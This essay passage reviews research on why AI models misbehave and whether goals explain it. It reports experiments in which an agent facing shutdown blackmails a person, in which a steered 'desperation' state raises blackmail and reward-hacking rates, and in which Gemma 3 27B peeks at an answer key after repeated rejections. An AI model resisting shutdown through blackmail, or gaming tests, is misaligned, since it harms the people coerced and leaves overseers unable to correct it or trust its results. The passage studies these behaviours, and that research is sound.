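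Jhaveri and colleagues argue that goals can't fully explain why models misbehave. In one test, an AI agent learns that it faces shutdown and could prevent it by blackmailing someone. Based on instrumental convergence, we would expect an agent with almost any goal to resist shutdown. Sofroniew and others altered a model's internal activity in a way that corresponds to desperation, and its rate of blackmail rose from 22 to 72 per cent. A similar change raised its rate of reward hacking from 5 to 70 per cent. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, neither the model's goals nor its understanding of the situation had changed.

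The goals may have changed. Hunger makes a rat want food more, and desperation might similarly strengthen a model's goal of avoiding shutdown. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model pursues one goal with constant strength, although directly altering a network's activity is a drastic intervention. Milder treatment can also have an effect. Gemma 3 27B became more likely to break the rules by looking at the answer key when Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected its answers.

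By late 2026, developers had much stronger models than any that these experiments on effort, preferences and error-incoherence are known to have covered. Even Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were no longer the most capable, and Zhou and Ackerman had left out the strongest models available when they ran their study because of the expense. Everitt and colleagues' scores are probably the most outdated, because developers want models that can stay on course through long tasks, and training for such tasks should correct faults like taking too few measurements.

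It is less clear that the same training would turn a model's ranking of countries or policies into an incentive, because few tasks would reward the model for acting on that ranking. The newest models may therefore pursue the goals people give them much more consistently without having a goal that carries over from one task to the next. Researchers could test this by changing what a model believes about the value of an outcome, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader's approval, and checking whether its behaviour changes across many unrelated tasks.
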